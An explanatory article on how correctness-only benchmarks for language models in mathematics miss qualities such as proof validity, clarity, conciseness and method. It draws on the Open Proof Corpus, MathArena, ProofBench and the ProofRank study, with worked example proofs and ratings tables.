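# Trade-offs between correctness and other qualities of language model output, and what correctness-only benchmarks hide

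## What does a correctness score tell you, and what does it leave out?

Researchers compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the output. In mathematics, programming and science, the rule usually tests whether the output is correct. A correctness-only benchmark gives every correct output the same score, so a muddled proof or an unreadable program can score as high as a clear one. The score can leave out length, clarity, structure, soundness of reasoning, and whether the model used the method the user asked for. Researchers have begun to measure these properties and to study whether training for correct answers makes these properties worse, and how much accuracy a user gives up by asking for them.

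### One theorem, two proofs

The first n odd numbers add up to n². For instance, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.

A proof by induction checks the first case and then shows that each case implies the next. It can prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². For n = 1, the sum is 1, which is 1². Suppose the first k odd numbers add up to k². The next odd number is 2k + 1, and k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)², so the first k + 1 odd numbers add up to (k + 1)². The statement therefore holds for every n.

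Another proof uses a square of dots with n rows and n columns, divided into nested L-shapes around one corner. The first L is the corner dot alone, the second is the 3 dots that border it, and the third is the 5 dots that border those. The k-th L has two arms of k dots that share one dot, so it contains 2k − 1 dots, which is the k-th odd number. The n L-shapes fill the square exactly, so the first n odd numbers add up to n².

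A grader would give both proofs full marks. Yet a child can follow the dot proof, which hardly needs words when drawn on paper. The induction proof needs some algebra and a form of argument that many students find hard to grasp, but it is easier to check line by line. It is also the only one of the two that would satisfy a user who asked for a proof by induction.

The same contrast appears in research mathematics. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, a model approached one problem with a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had identified but found too tedious to pursue. A correctness score doesn't measure how tedious a solution is.

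### What counts as correct

"Correct" has several meanings in this field, some stricter than others. The weakest in common use is final-answer correctness, which requires only that the final answer match the known one, whatever the reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes the usual procedure: the model puts its answer in a set format, typically inside a LaTeX box, and the grader compares it with the answer on file. This takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute, but it can also reward a guess. A model asked to add up the first 50 odd numbers could notice that the running totals go 1, 4, 9, 16, guess 2,500, and get full credit without having proved anything.

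Full-solution correctness requires a right answer and a valid justification with no necessary step missing. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* that many theorems have no separate answer to match. Where there is one, finding it can be the easy part. One of their examples, from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), is to find all positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every sufficiently large n. A contestant may guess the only solution, a = b = 1, in a minute, but nearly all the work lies in ruling out every other pair.

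Marking full solutions requires experts, who need rules to follow. Ma and colleagues' marking scheme for one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad divides seven points among four stages of the argument and caps the mark at five if a key lemma is flawed. When more than one expert marked a solution, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

A formally verified proof removes most of this judgement. Its author writes it in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every inference. But somebody first has to translate the theorem into a formal statement, and if the translation is wrong, the computer checks a proof of something else.

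Code usually counts as correct if it passes tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to write, and software maintainers reject some code that passes all of them. Accuracy, the share of problems that a model gets right, therefore means little without knowing which standard the grader applied.

### How often a right answer comes with a valid proof

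*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest measurement of the gap between answers and proofs. It contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 competition problems, written by six models. Thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or people who had reached the last stages of selection for it, marked each proof correct or incorrect. One part of the corpus covers 112 problems from 2025 contests that ask only for a final answer. For these, the researchers kept only solutions with the right answer, and the judges then read the reasoning.

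Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When judges also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Dekoninck and colleagues report that only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems, and geometry had the most of any main branch of competition mathematics.

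The judges made mistakes too. Two of them independently marked about a tenth of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of it. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904 and p is about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked a flaw, so the labels probably overstate the models' correctness a little, and the true gaps may be wider. Judges could also decline to mark a proof they found too convoluted, so even this standard depends partly on how a proof reads.

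All six models are old, dating from the first half of 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026) reports newer results from MathArena, a platform on which researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT test models on mathematics. In that report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 98% for its proofs on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model available before the 2025 contest scored just under 5% on that year's problems.

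The gap may therefore have nearly closed for the strongest models, but it is less clear that it has closed for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MathArena's final-answer problems and 47.0% on the Olympiad proofs, while DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 76.1% and 60.7%, so which model ranks higher depends on whether answers or proofs are graded. This evidence is weaker than the corpus's because the answers and proofs come from different problems, and the Olympiad has only six problems, which *Beyond Benchmarks* itself warns is too few to rank models reliably.

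A correctness score also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. Only 114 stated openly that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those. Such an admission scores zero, as does a confident false proof, although a reader can set the admission aside at once and may spend hours checking the false proof.

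MathArena tests this behaviour separately, and the results could not have been inferred from the Olympiad scores. Its researchers alter statements from recent papers to make them false, then ask models to prove them. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it has no proof. GPT-5.4, which scored 95.2% on the Olympiad, passed 37.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7%, and many other models passed less than 20%.

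### Training, traces and judges

Many models that are strong at mathematics became so partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces attempts at a problem, a rule assigns each attempt a reward, and an update to the model makes the rewarded kind of attempt more likely. In outcome-only training, the reward depends only on whether the final result is right. Ma and colleagues attribute models' especially strong performance on final-answer problems to this kind of training, since a program can compute the reward without checking the argument. Under such a rule, the induction, the dots and the guess from 1, 4, 9, 16 would all receive the same reward. The rule neither rewards nor penalizes good exposition, and only experiments can show whether exposition gets worse under it.

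Models of this kind usually write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before the final response that the user receives. Companies often hide the trace from the user. A trace may run to thousands of words of false starts and end in a response of ten lines. Training can therefore lengthen the trace without lengthening the response, so a study that measures only one doesn't show whether the other got longer.

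Because expert graders are slow and expensive, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares outputs. The best judges come close to people when they only have to mark an answer correct or incorrect. GPT-5 matched the human labels in the Open Proof Corpus 89.3% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 90.4% of the time. But LLM judges also have biases. Three of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues tested as both prover and judge were worse at judging their own proofs than those of other models. On the 2026 Olympiad, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own solutions 58.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%, while human reviewers settled on 47.0%. GPT-5.4's marks stayed within a point of the human ones. Researchers can at least catch such errors when the question is whether a proof is valid. A biased judge of clarity or elegance is harder to spot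 because people themselves disagree about those qualities.

### When every model gets full marks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the scores no longer separate them. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 97% on both AIME and HMMT, two American high-school math contests with short numerical answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* described such benchmarks as "no longer useful for distinguishing among frontier models".

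Models took longer to reach top scores on formal proof. *ProofBench*, a test run by the evaluation company Vals AI, consists of 100 unpublished problems from graduate and advanced undergraduate mathematics. The model receives each theorem in English and in Lean. It can search Mathlib, Lean's library of known results, and try out code, and it has 40 turns to submit a proof. A proof earns credit only if it passes Lean's checker. *FormalProofBench*, a similar test, reported a best score of 33.5% for a general-purpose model. On 29 October 2026, *ProofBench* (Vals AI, 2026) listed four systems tied at 100%.

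| System | Score | Cost per problem | Tokens per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | $0.56 | 420,000 | 5 min 48 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | $0.96 | 262,000 | 5 min 51 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | $2.70 | 298,000 | 7 min 58 s |
| AlephProver | 100% | $9.35 | not given | 18 min 28 s |

AlephProver, a specialised prover from Logical Intelligence, cost almost 17 times as much per problem as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 used 38% fewer tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) than Sonnet but cost 71% more. Four other systems scored 99%, including GPT-6.1 Sol at $0.23 a problem, so the top eight differ by at most one theorem.

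Whether a system proves that theorem can depend on its budget. AlephProver, the only entrant to run twice, scored 99 on its first run, with a limit of $75 per problem. Logical Intelligence then told Vals AI that the limit was lower than it had intended and asked for a second run at $500, in which AlephProver found the missing proof for $113.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. DeepSeek V4 scored 16%, but nearly all the proofs it submitted passed; on most problems it used up its 40 turns without submitting one. Vals AI warns that differences between models near the bottom of the leaderboard mostly reflect whether they finish. The standard for a "verified" proof also changed. An earlier version of the grader rejected proofs that use a command called native_decide, which relies on compiled code as well as Lean's small trusted core. Vals AI later decided to accept them, which changed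 the results of seven models.

Cost, tokens and time measure the effort of finding a proof, including searches and failed attempts, but the leaderboard has no column for how long or clear the proof itself is. In one example that Vals AI publishes, the task is to find a bounded continuous function on the positive numbers that tends to zero but belongs to no Lᵖ space, meaning that the integral of its p-th power is infinite for every p > 0. The function 1/log(x + 2) works because the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of x, so for every p the p-th power of the function eventually exceeds a constant multiple of 1/x, whose integral is infinite. The accepted Lean proof takes 66 lines, though one half or twice as long would have earned the same mark, and a reader who does not already know the idea has to work to find it.

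An unrelated dataset by Ma and colleagues is also called *ProofBench*, and a score on one doesn't indicate how a model would score on the other. Theirs contains 145 competition problems and 435 solutions that three models from 2025 wrote in ordinary mathematical prose. Human experts marked each solution from 0 to 7, and the strongest model earned a 6 or a 7 on fewer than 30% of the problems.

### Four claims that need different evidence

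Critics of correctness scores often fail to separate four claims, although evidence for one is seldom evidence for another. The claims are that equally accurate models differ in other ways, that training for correctness changes those other properties, that asking a model for another property lowers its accuracy, and that ranking models by correctness misleads some users.

To show that equally accurate models differ in other ways, a researcher has to compare their correct outputs on the same problems. Averaging over everything each model gets right would be misleading, because a weaker model solves mostly easy problems, which tend to have short proofs. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares two models only on problems that both have solved. Graders' general impressions are harder to interpret. MathArena's human graders found GPT-5.4's Olympiad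 proofs easier to follow than those of other models, but GPT-5.4 also got far more of them right than most of its rivals, which may partly explain why its writing seemed better.

A trade-off exists when the same system, at a given level of ability, can gain in one property only by losing in another. A difference between two models does not by itself show a trade-off. Suppose two models each prove 90 theorems out of 100, but one writes proofs half as long. If anything, this suggests that brevity and accuracy are compatible, since one model has both.

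Testing the claim about training requires comparing versions of a single model, either trained from the same starting point with two different rewards or measured before and after one round of training. Models from different companies are unsuitable because they differ in size, data and much else, and any of these could explain a difference in style. In a before-and-after comparison, the researcher also has to look only at problems the model could solve both times, because training usually lets the model solve harder problems, and harder problems need longer solutions.

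It is easier to test whether a request lowers accuracy, by giving the same model the same problems with and without the request and counting how many it gets right. The result can depend on the standard of correctness. A model that has to be brief may keep its final answers but drop steps from its proofs, which lowers its accuracy when full solutions are graded but not when only final answers are. A request for a particular method can also change the problem. Induction works well for the sum of odd numbers, but many theorems have no natural proof by induction, and a drop in accuracy on those would reflect the difficulty of the request at least as much as any weakness in following it.

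Measurements of models alone cannot establish that rankings mislead people, because that also depends on what those people need. Ugly reasoning doesn't matter to an engineer who only passes the final number to another program, but it does matter to a student who asked for a proof by induction if the model gives a proof using a square of dots instead. A researcher would need to find out what a particular group of users wants, which model the ranking would lead them to pick, and whether a different model would have served them better on their own work. For users who mainly care about cost, the tie on Vals AI's leaderboard is partial evidence, since four systems with identical scores differ almost seventeenfold in cost. The tie itself doesn't mislead anyone, but it leaves buyers to choose on other grounds, and of those the leaderboard reports only cost, tokens and time.

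## How can the quality of a correct proof be measured?

Mathematicians often judge proofs on more than validity. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, searched 1.83 million words from MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians answer one another's questions, for the words people put before "proof". "Simple proof" appeared 223 times, "elegant proof" 36 times and "valid proof" 20 times. To build a benchmark from such words, someone has to decide who judges the proofs and on what scale, and check whether two judges would agree. Petrov and colleagues tried to do this for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose with ProofRank, introduced in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*.

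### Rating one proof or comparing two

The simplest method is to ask people to rate a proof. Inglis and Aberdein did this with 112 mathematicians and a short proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem, which says that given finitely many points in the plane, not all on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof considers every line through at least two of the points and, among all pairs of such a line and a point not on it, picks the pair with the smallest distance. If the line in that pair contained three of the points, two of them would lie on the same side of the foot of the perpendicular from the chosen point. The one nearer the foot would then be closer to the line joining the chosen point and the farther one than the chosen point is to its own line. This contradicts the choice of the pair, so the line contains exactly two of the points.

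Inglis and Aberdein took this proof from a book that describes it as "simply the best", but the mathematicians disagreed about its quality. They marked how well each of 20 adjectives fitted the proof, and the researchers combined the answers into scores for aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility, all of which varied widely. One group of 51 found the proof beautiful, precise, useful and not intricate. Another 25 found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and the remaining 36 gave it low scores on everything.

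Some of this disagreement may come from the scale, since one person's "moderately accurate" may be another's "very accurate". Asking which of two proofs is better avoids that problem. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians to compare proofs of one proposition by how well each proof explained it, and found an extremely high level of agreement. But the two studies used different proofs and asked about different qualities, so the change of format may not fully explain the higher agreement.

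Petrov and colleagues tested LLM judges on the same solutions in two formats. When a judge scored each solution from 0 to 10, the scores agreed with human preferences about 66% of the time, both on how tedious the written working was and on how sophisticated the ideas were. A judge that saw two solutions side by side agreed with people 82.1% of the time on tedium and 85.3% on sophistication. The human preferences were also choices between two solutions, which probably favoured the side-by-side judge. However, the human annotators had started with scores from 0 to 5 and found them too noisy to use.

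### How ProofRank selects correct proofs

ProofRank has 382 competition problems, all with a known final answer. Of these, 241 come from IMO-AnswerBench, a collection of olympiad-level problems with short answers, and 141 from contests and problem sets on MathArena. Petrov and colleagues left out the easiest contest problems, whose solutions would hardly differ, and any problem without a published human solution.

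The model has to write a full proof. It is told to explain each step, show every calculation, use only well-known theorems, and say when it is unsure. ProofRank scores only the final response, not the reasoning trace.

The researchers studied proofs using problems that have final answers because a known answer makes checking much cheaper. They had considered problems that require only a proof, but the cheaper models they tried as graders were either too inaccurate or biased towards some of the models under test, and a stronger grader would have cost too much. They settled on a two-stage filter. An answer check compares the final answer with the known one, and a completeness check then tests whether the response justifies every step, but not whether the steps are right. They reasoned that a complete argument that ends at the right answer is probably valid.

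The model in the previous section guessed the sum of the first 50 odd numbers from the pattern 1, 4, 9, 16. Its answer of 2,500 would pass the answer check, but its solution should fail the completeness check, whose instructions list generalizing from an unproved pattern as a serious gap. A fully written but mistaken argument that happened to reach 2,500 could pass both checks.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, runs both checks. To test the filter, Petrov and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of GPT-5.4, a stronger model, and settled each disagreement by hand. By that standard, the filter was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a smaller model trained specifically to grade proofs. The 93.5% may be slightly too high, because nobody checked the cases where the filter and GPT-5.4 agreed, and both could have been wrong.

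In 10 of the 13 known errors, the filter accepted a solution that lacked an important step. Such a solution is likely to look shorter and simpler than a complete one, so these errors probably make models that skip steps look better than they are.

### What the five measures mean

**Conciseness** depends on how much of a proof can be cut without changing the argument. GPT-OSS-120B shortens the proof while keeping every necessary step. The proof's compressibility is its original length divided by the length of the shortened version. A 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words has a compressibility of 3.5, and one that cannot be shortened has a compressibility of 1. The shortened version's length is an estimate of the length of the shortest equivalent text, which nobody can be sure of having found. Of two proofs, the one with the lower compressibility is more concise, but a difference of less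 than 10% counts as a tie.

A long proof can therefore score better than a short one. A 1,000-word proof that shrinks to 800 words has a compressibility of 1.25, while a 200-word proof that shrinks to 100 has a compressibility of 2, which is worse. This measure doesn't penalize a model for a hard problem or a method that takes many words, but it also gives no credit for finding a shorter method, so a page of tight algebra can count as more concise than three slightly wordy sentences about a square of dots.

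An LLM judge compares two solutions on **computational ease** and **cognitive simplicity**, and can declare a tie on either. For computational ease, it decides which solution would take longer to follow line by line. It considers notation, unclear definitions and the amount of written calculation, and is instructed to ignore how clever the ideas are. For cognitive simplicity, it decides which solution uses the more ingenious or specialized ideas, or has to combine more of them, and ignores length and calculation.

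"Simple" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The dot proof from the previous section involves almost no calculation, so it should score well on computational ease. A child would probably find it simpler than the induction proof. But a judge might rate it as less cognitively simple, because induction is a standard method and a clever construction counts as complexity under the instructions.

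One of two correct proofs can also be better in one quality and worse in another. One ProofRank problem asks how many rooks can stand on a 2025 × 2025 board if none may attack four others. Filling the border gives 4 × 2025 − 4 = 8,096 rooks. Step-3.5-Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, proved that this is the maximum. A rook inside the border must have at least one direction with no other rook, or it would attack four others. The border square in that direction is therefore empty, and no two inner rooks can be matched to the same empty square. This means there are at least as many empty border squares as inner rooks, so the total cannot exceed 8,096.

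Google's Gemini 3 Flash got the same bound by counting the rooks at the ends of rows and columns and correcting for overlaps. Its proof was 526 words long, compared with 653 for Step-3.5-Flash's. Petrov and colleagues report that two annotators independently judged Step-3.5-Flash's proof more verbose, but also more elegant and insightful, with simpler ideas and less calculation.

**Diversity** measures how much a model varies its approach. The model attempts each problem four times, and an LLM groups the correct solutions by their main technique. ProofRank then computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of correct solutions in group i. For example, if two of four correct solutions share a technique and the other two each use their own, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is about 1.04. With four correct solutions, the entropy ranges from 0, when all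 use the same technique, to ln 4, about 1.39, when all use different ones. With only two, it can reach at most ln 2, about 0.69, so the measure partly depends on accuracy. ProofRank measures diversity on 119 problems for which human solutions fall into at least three groups.

There is no answer key for grouping proofs by technique, so Petrov and colleagues checked whether the LLM's grouping of two solutions depended on which others it saw. When they removed some of the solutions, the old and new groupings agreed on about 88% of pairs. An LLM that put every solution in one group would score 100% on this test, so the researchers also read through the groups to check that they made sense.

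**Adaptivity** is the ability to give a correct proof using a technique that the user asked for. There are 445 requests across 237 problems, and the techniques come from human solutions, so each is known to work. The proof has to rely mainly on the technique, not just mention it. The researchers removed techniques that GPT-OSS-120B had already used without being asked, since those might be too easy, but this puts GPT-OSS-120B at a disadvantage. In a check of 100 correct solutions, the judge was right about the technique in an estimated 91%.

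Adaptivity is the only one of the five for which a higher score is always better. An expert may want a compressed argument, while a beginner may need the steps an expert would cut, and someone translating a proof into Lean may want every detail. Proofs full of calculation are tiring to read but tend to skip fewer steps. Cognitively simple proofs are quicker to check but less likely to contain an unfamiliar idea. Varied solutions help a teacher who wants to show several approaches to a problem, but they hinder someone who needs the same answer every time a question is asked.

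Petrov and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about what makes a proof good. In the abstract listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they called many components of proof quality "broadly valued" and said proofs should be concise. They dropped both statements from the November 2026 revision.

### Reading the ratings

ProofRank turns its comparisons into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate the strength of competitors from the results of their contests. Each language model gets a strength β on each measure, and the probability that model A beats model B is:

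P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ))

The term γ accounts for LLM judges' tendency to favour the solution they read first. Petrov and colleagues also randomize the order of the solutions and count a tie as half a win for each model. They choose the strengths that make the observed results most likely, then convert each strength β to a rating r = 400β + 1200.

A gap of 400 points is therefore a difference of 1 in β. Ignoring the effect of order, the stronger model wins 1/(1 + e⁻¹) of comparisons, or about 73%. The 13 main models span only 242 points on cognitive simplicity, a difference of 0.605 in β, so the top model beats the bottom one about 65% of the time. On conciseness they span just over 1,800 points, a difference of about 4.5 in β, so the top model beats the bottom one about 99% of the time.

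The usual chess formula does not correctly convert these ratings to win rates, although they look like chess ratings. ProofRank uses powers of e instead of powers of 10, so a 400-point lead means odds of about 2.7 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 in chess. A 242-point lead therefore means winning 65% of the time, while the chess formula would give about 80%.

A rating gap also shows how often one model wins, but indicates little about how large the difference is. Suppose one model's proofs always have a compressibility 15% higher than another's. The first model would lose every comparison and be rated far lower, though a reader might save only a few sentences per proof by reading the second model's proofs instead. Average compressibility is more useful for judging the reader's burden, but a few odd outputs can distort it. For example, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes printed its whole solution twice,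 which raises its average considerably but affects its rating only through the comparisons that involve those solutions.

Small gaps between the 13 models' ratings may be noise, because the 95% confidence intervals extend about 10 to 57 points on either side of the rating, depending on the model and the measure.

### Do people agree with the measures?

Three of the paper's authors and one outside annotator with IMO-level experience compared pairs of solutions. They made 112 judgments for each quality, and 62 of the pairs had judgments from two people. Petrov and colleagues scored agreement as 100% if both people gave the same judgment, 50% if one chose a solution and the other had no preference, and 0% if they chose opposite solutions. Two people who always chose one of the two solutions at random would average 50%.

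| Quality | Agreement between two people | ProofRank's agreement with people | Cheaper method's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 58.2% | 59.9% | 42.3% (word count) |
| Computational ease | 84.8% | 82.1% | 66.7% (score from 0 to 10) |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.7% | 85.3% | 66.1% (score from 0 to 10) |

On computational ease and cognitive simplicity, the LLM judge agreed with the human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the judge applies the definitions much as these annotators did. But there were only four annotators, all strong at competition mathematics, and three had helped design the benchmark. The fourth, an outsider, agreed with those three on these two qualities slightly more often than they agreed among themselves, which is reassuring, but that comparison rests on 22 pairs. The researchers also used their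 validation experiments to improve the judge's instructions. If they tuned the instructions on the same pairs they used to measure agreement, the agreement figures are somewhat too high.

Even these annotators sometimes disagreed. On the rook problem, they compared a proof by Zhipu AI's GLM-5 with one by GPT-5.4. GLM-5 used the same idea as Step-3.5-Flash but added formal definitions and a lemma. GPT-5.4 defined a quantity that measures how far each rook falls short of three attacks and summed it over the board. One annotator thought GLM-5's proof was conceptually harder, and the other thought GPT-5.4's was. Which proof is harder probably depends on whether the reader is more comfortable with formal definitions or with abstract counting.

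The judge can also find differences where people find none. It rated one solution heavier than another, although the two used almost the same calculations and both annotators had called them a tie. Petrov and colleagues suspect that it was reacting to the length of the working and the numbered steps. They argue that such errors average out over hundreds of comparisons. Random errors do, but a consistent bias against numbered steps would lower the rating of every model that uses them. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is also one of the 13 ranked models, so any preference for its own style would raise its rating.

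### The trouble with conciseness

An agreement rate of 58% on 62 pairs is hard to distinguish from chance. In one example from Petrov and colleagues, GLM-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both found all the whole numbers k for which 2k³ has exactly 2k divisors (1, 4 and 10). GLM-5 gave the same quantity three different names in different parts of its proof, while Gemini 3.1 Pro padded its proof with remarks such as "All solutions hold perfectly without error". One annotator found GLM-5's proof more verbose, and the other chose Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so they weighed these kinds of waste differently.

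Verbosity was easier to judge when little else differed. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved one geometry problem by the same route, in 491 and 987 words respectively. Both annotators called the longer proof more verbose and rated the two tied on everything else. Agreement may therefore be much higher when one proof is clearly more padded, and sorting the pairs by how much their compressibility differs would be a good way to check.

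The low agreement between people makes it hard to say whether compressibility is a good measure. It matched human judgments 59.9% of the time, and no measure could do much better when people match each other only 58% of the time. The low agreement also weakens the case against counting words, whose 42.3% match might be partly due to chance. Comparing the two measures is more informative because both were tested on the same pairs, and compressibility did better.

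The researchers show that the measure is repeatable. When they replaced GPT-OSS-120B with Grok 4.1 Fast as the rewriter, the new model cut more text from every set of proofs, but the ranking barely changed. An automated check found that 94.1% of GPT-OSS-120B's rewrites preserved the full argument, and excluding the rest changed no rating by more than about 15 points. A conciseness rating is therefore a fairly reliable guide to how much text another model can remove. The human judgments are too inconsistent to show whether readers would find the remaining text better.

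### Qualities the ratings leave out

The annotators also judged elegance and insightfulness, which ProofRank does not rate. Overall, they agreed 83.0% of the time on elegance and 85.1% on insightfulness, so people can agree on qualities that sound subjective. But the three authors may have developed a shared taste by working together. On elegance, they agreed with each other 89.0% of the time and with the outside annotator 72.7% of the time, though much of that gap could be due to chance in a sample of 22 pairs.

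The rated measures are poor substitutes for these qualities. Computational ease correlated moderately with elegance (0.51), and cognitive simplicity correlated weakly with insightfulness (0.28). Inglis and Aberdein (2014) similarly found, in *Beauty is not simplicity*, that mathematicians' judgments of beauty and simplicity are almost entirely unrelated. A model could therefore score well on all of ProofRank's measures and still write proofs that few mathematicians would call beautiful.

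Another way to validate a judge is to compare its scores with decisions that people have already made in their work. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) did this for formal proofs in Lean, where the proof checker has already verified correctness. It used 218 theorems and definitions from proposed additions to Mathlib, each with an initial version that reviewers sent back and a later one that they accepted. Six LLM judges scored both versions on five qualities, including clear structure, good use of existing results and adherence to Mathlib's conventions. They gave the accepted version the higher score between 63.5% and 80.8% of the time, depending on the judge.

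These reviewers were deciding what to admit to a library they maintain, so their preferences had practical consequences. They were also enforcing that library's rules, which may not matter to a student reading a proof. ProofRank's annotators had no particular reader in mind. Petrov and colleagues suggest running the comparisons separately with school students, undergraduates, teachers and research mathematicians, which would show how much the ratings depend on the audience.

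### Why only correct proofs are compared

A wrong proof can easily be short and simple, because it can leave out the hard part. To see how much this matters, Petrov and colleagues recalculated each model's rating on every measure except adaptivity, using all solutions, right or wrong. This lowered 18 of the 20 ratings for the five most accurate models and raised 26 of the 32 ratings for the other eight.

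Step-3.5-Flash, which solved 34.3% of the problems, gained between 142 and 326 points, rising from sixth to second on conciseness and from seventh to first on computational ease. The researchers read its wrong solutions and found that many gave only a high-level, mistaken argument. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, lost between 133 and 376 points because its complete proofs were now compared with other models' simple, incorrect solutions.

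Requiring only a correct final answer shrank most of the distortions but did not change their direction, and Step-3.5-Flash returned to within about 60 points of its original ratings. Gemini 3 Flash, however, gained more under this rule than with no filter. The solutions that raised its ratings most were apparently those that reached the right answer without justifying it, and only the completeness check removes them. Style ratings that filter only for a correct final answer would therefore still reward leaving out parts of the proof.

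Petrov and colleagues compared each pair of models only on problems both had solved, to remove the effect of difficulty. To check that this was enough, they recalculated the ratings using only problems that at least nine of the 13 models had solved, which left 131 of the 382 problems for the measures based on single proofs. The order of the models hardly changed on any of the five measures, with rank correlations between 0.956 and 0.995, where 1 means an identical order.

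## Do equally accurate models write equally good proofs?

Two models can solve nearly the same share of problems and still write very different proofs. In ProofRank's results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash are less than one percentage point apart in accuracy, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proofs are far more concise and involve much less calculation. The models differ less in how simple their ideas are, and hardly at all in how varied their methods are.

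The table gives the main results from the November 2026 revision by Petrov and colleagues. Accuracy is the share of the 382 problems on which a model's solution passed both of ProofRank's checks. Compressibility is an average, and lower values mean more concise solutions. The last four columns are ratings.

| Model | Accuracy | Compressibility | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity |
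|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1.46 | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1.93 | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 1236 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1.43 | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.2% | 2.90 | 463 | 852 | 1096 | 1227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 3.51 | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.5% | 1.92 | 1463 | 1215 | 1098 | 1253 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 2.78 | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 1132 |
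| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% | 2.39 | 1144 | 988 | 1266 | 1311 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.1% | 1.98 | 1383 | 1064 | 1098 | 1179 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 34.3% | 2.01 | 1345 | 1151 | 1145 | 1194 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.4% | 2.09 | 1407 | 990 | 1184 | 1129 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.8% | 2.39 | 1117 | 1260 | 1247 | 1094 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 2.64 | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 |

### Pairs with the same accuracy

DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved about 275 problems and Gemini 3.7 Flash about 272. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points, so a gap of three problems does not show that either model is more accurate.

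Their conciseness ratings are 1,510 points apart, or 3.775 in strength, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro should win 1/(1 + e^−3.775) of comparisons, or about 98%. On computational ease, the gap is 784 points, or 1.96 in strength, so it should win about 88%. The same formula gives 63% for cognitive simplicity and 51% for diversity. These percentages are estimates from ratings fitted to all the models' results, not counts of direct comparisons between these two.

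Judging by the compressibility of their proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would typically write about 430 words for an argument that needs 300, and Gemini 3.7 Flash about 870.

Part of the gap probably comes from the instructions. The standard prompt asks for thoroughness and warns that a judge will lower the grade for steps that aren't properly explained, so a wordy model may just be following these instructions. When Petrov and colleagues told every model to focus on being concise, the gap between these two shrank to 440 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro should still win about 75% of comparisons. The ratings in the table describe how models write when nobody has asked for a particular style, which is how many people use them.

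In other pairs with similar accuracy, the gap in proof quality is smaller, or each model leads on a different measure. Grok 4.1 Fast and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B solved 31.4% and 29.3% of the problems. Grok is expected to write the more concise proof about 71% of the time, and Qwen the one with less calculation about 74% of the time. GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are also about equally accurate, but DeepSeek-V3.2 is ahead on both measures, with expected win rates of 68% on conciseness and 60% on computational ease.

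### What the differences look like on the page

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the wordiest of the 13 models. Its proofs are on average 3.5 times as long as they need to be. In the first version of the paper, Petrov and colleagues reported that it almost always restates the goal, defines every step in great detail, and often repeats the result before the final answer.

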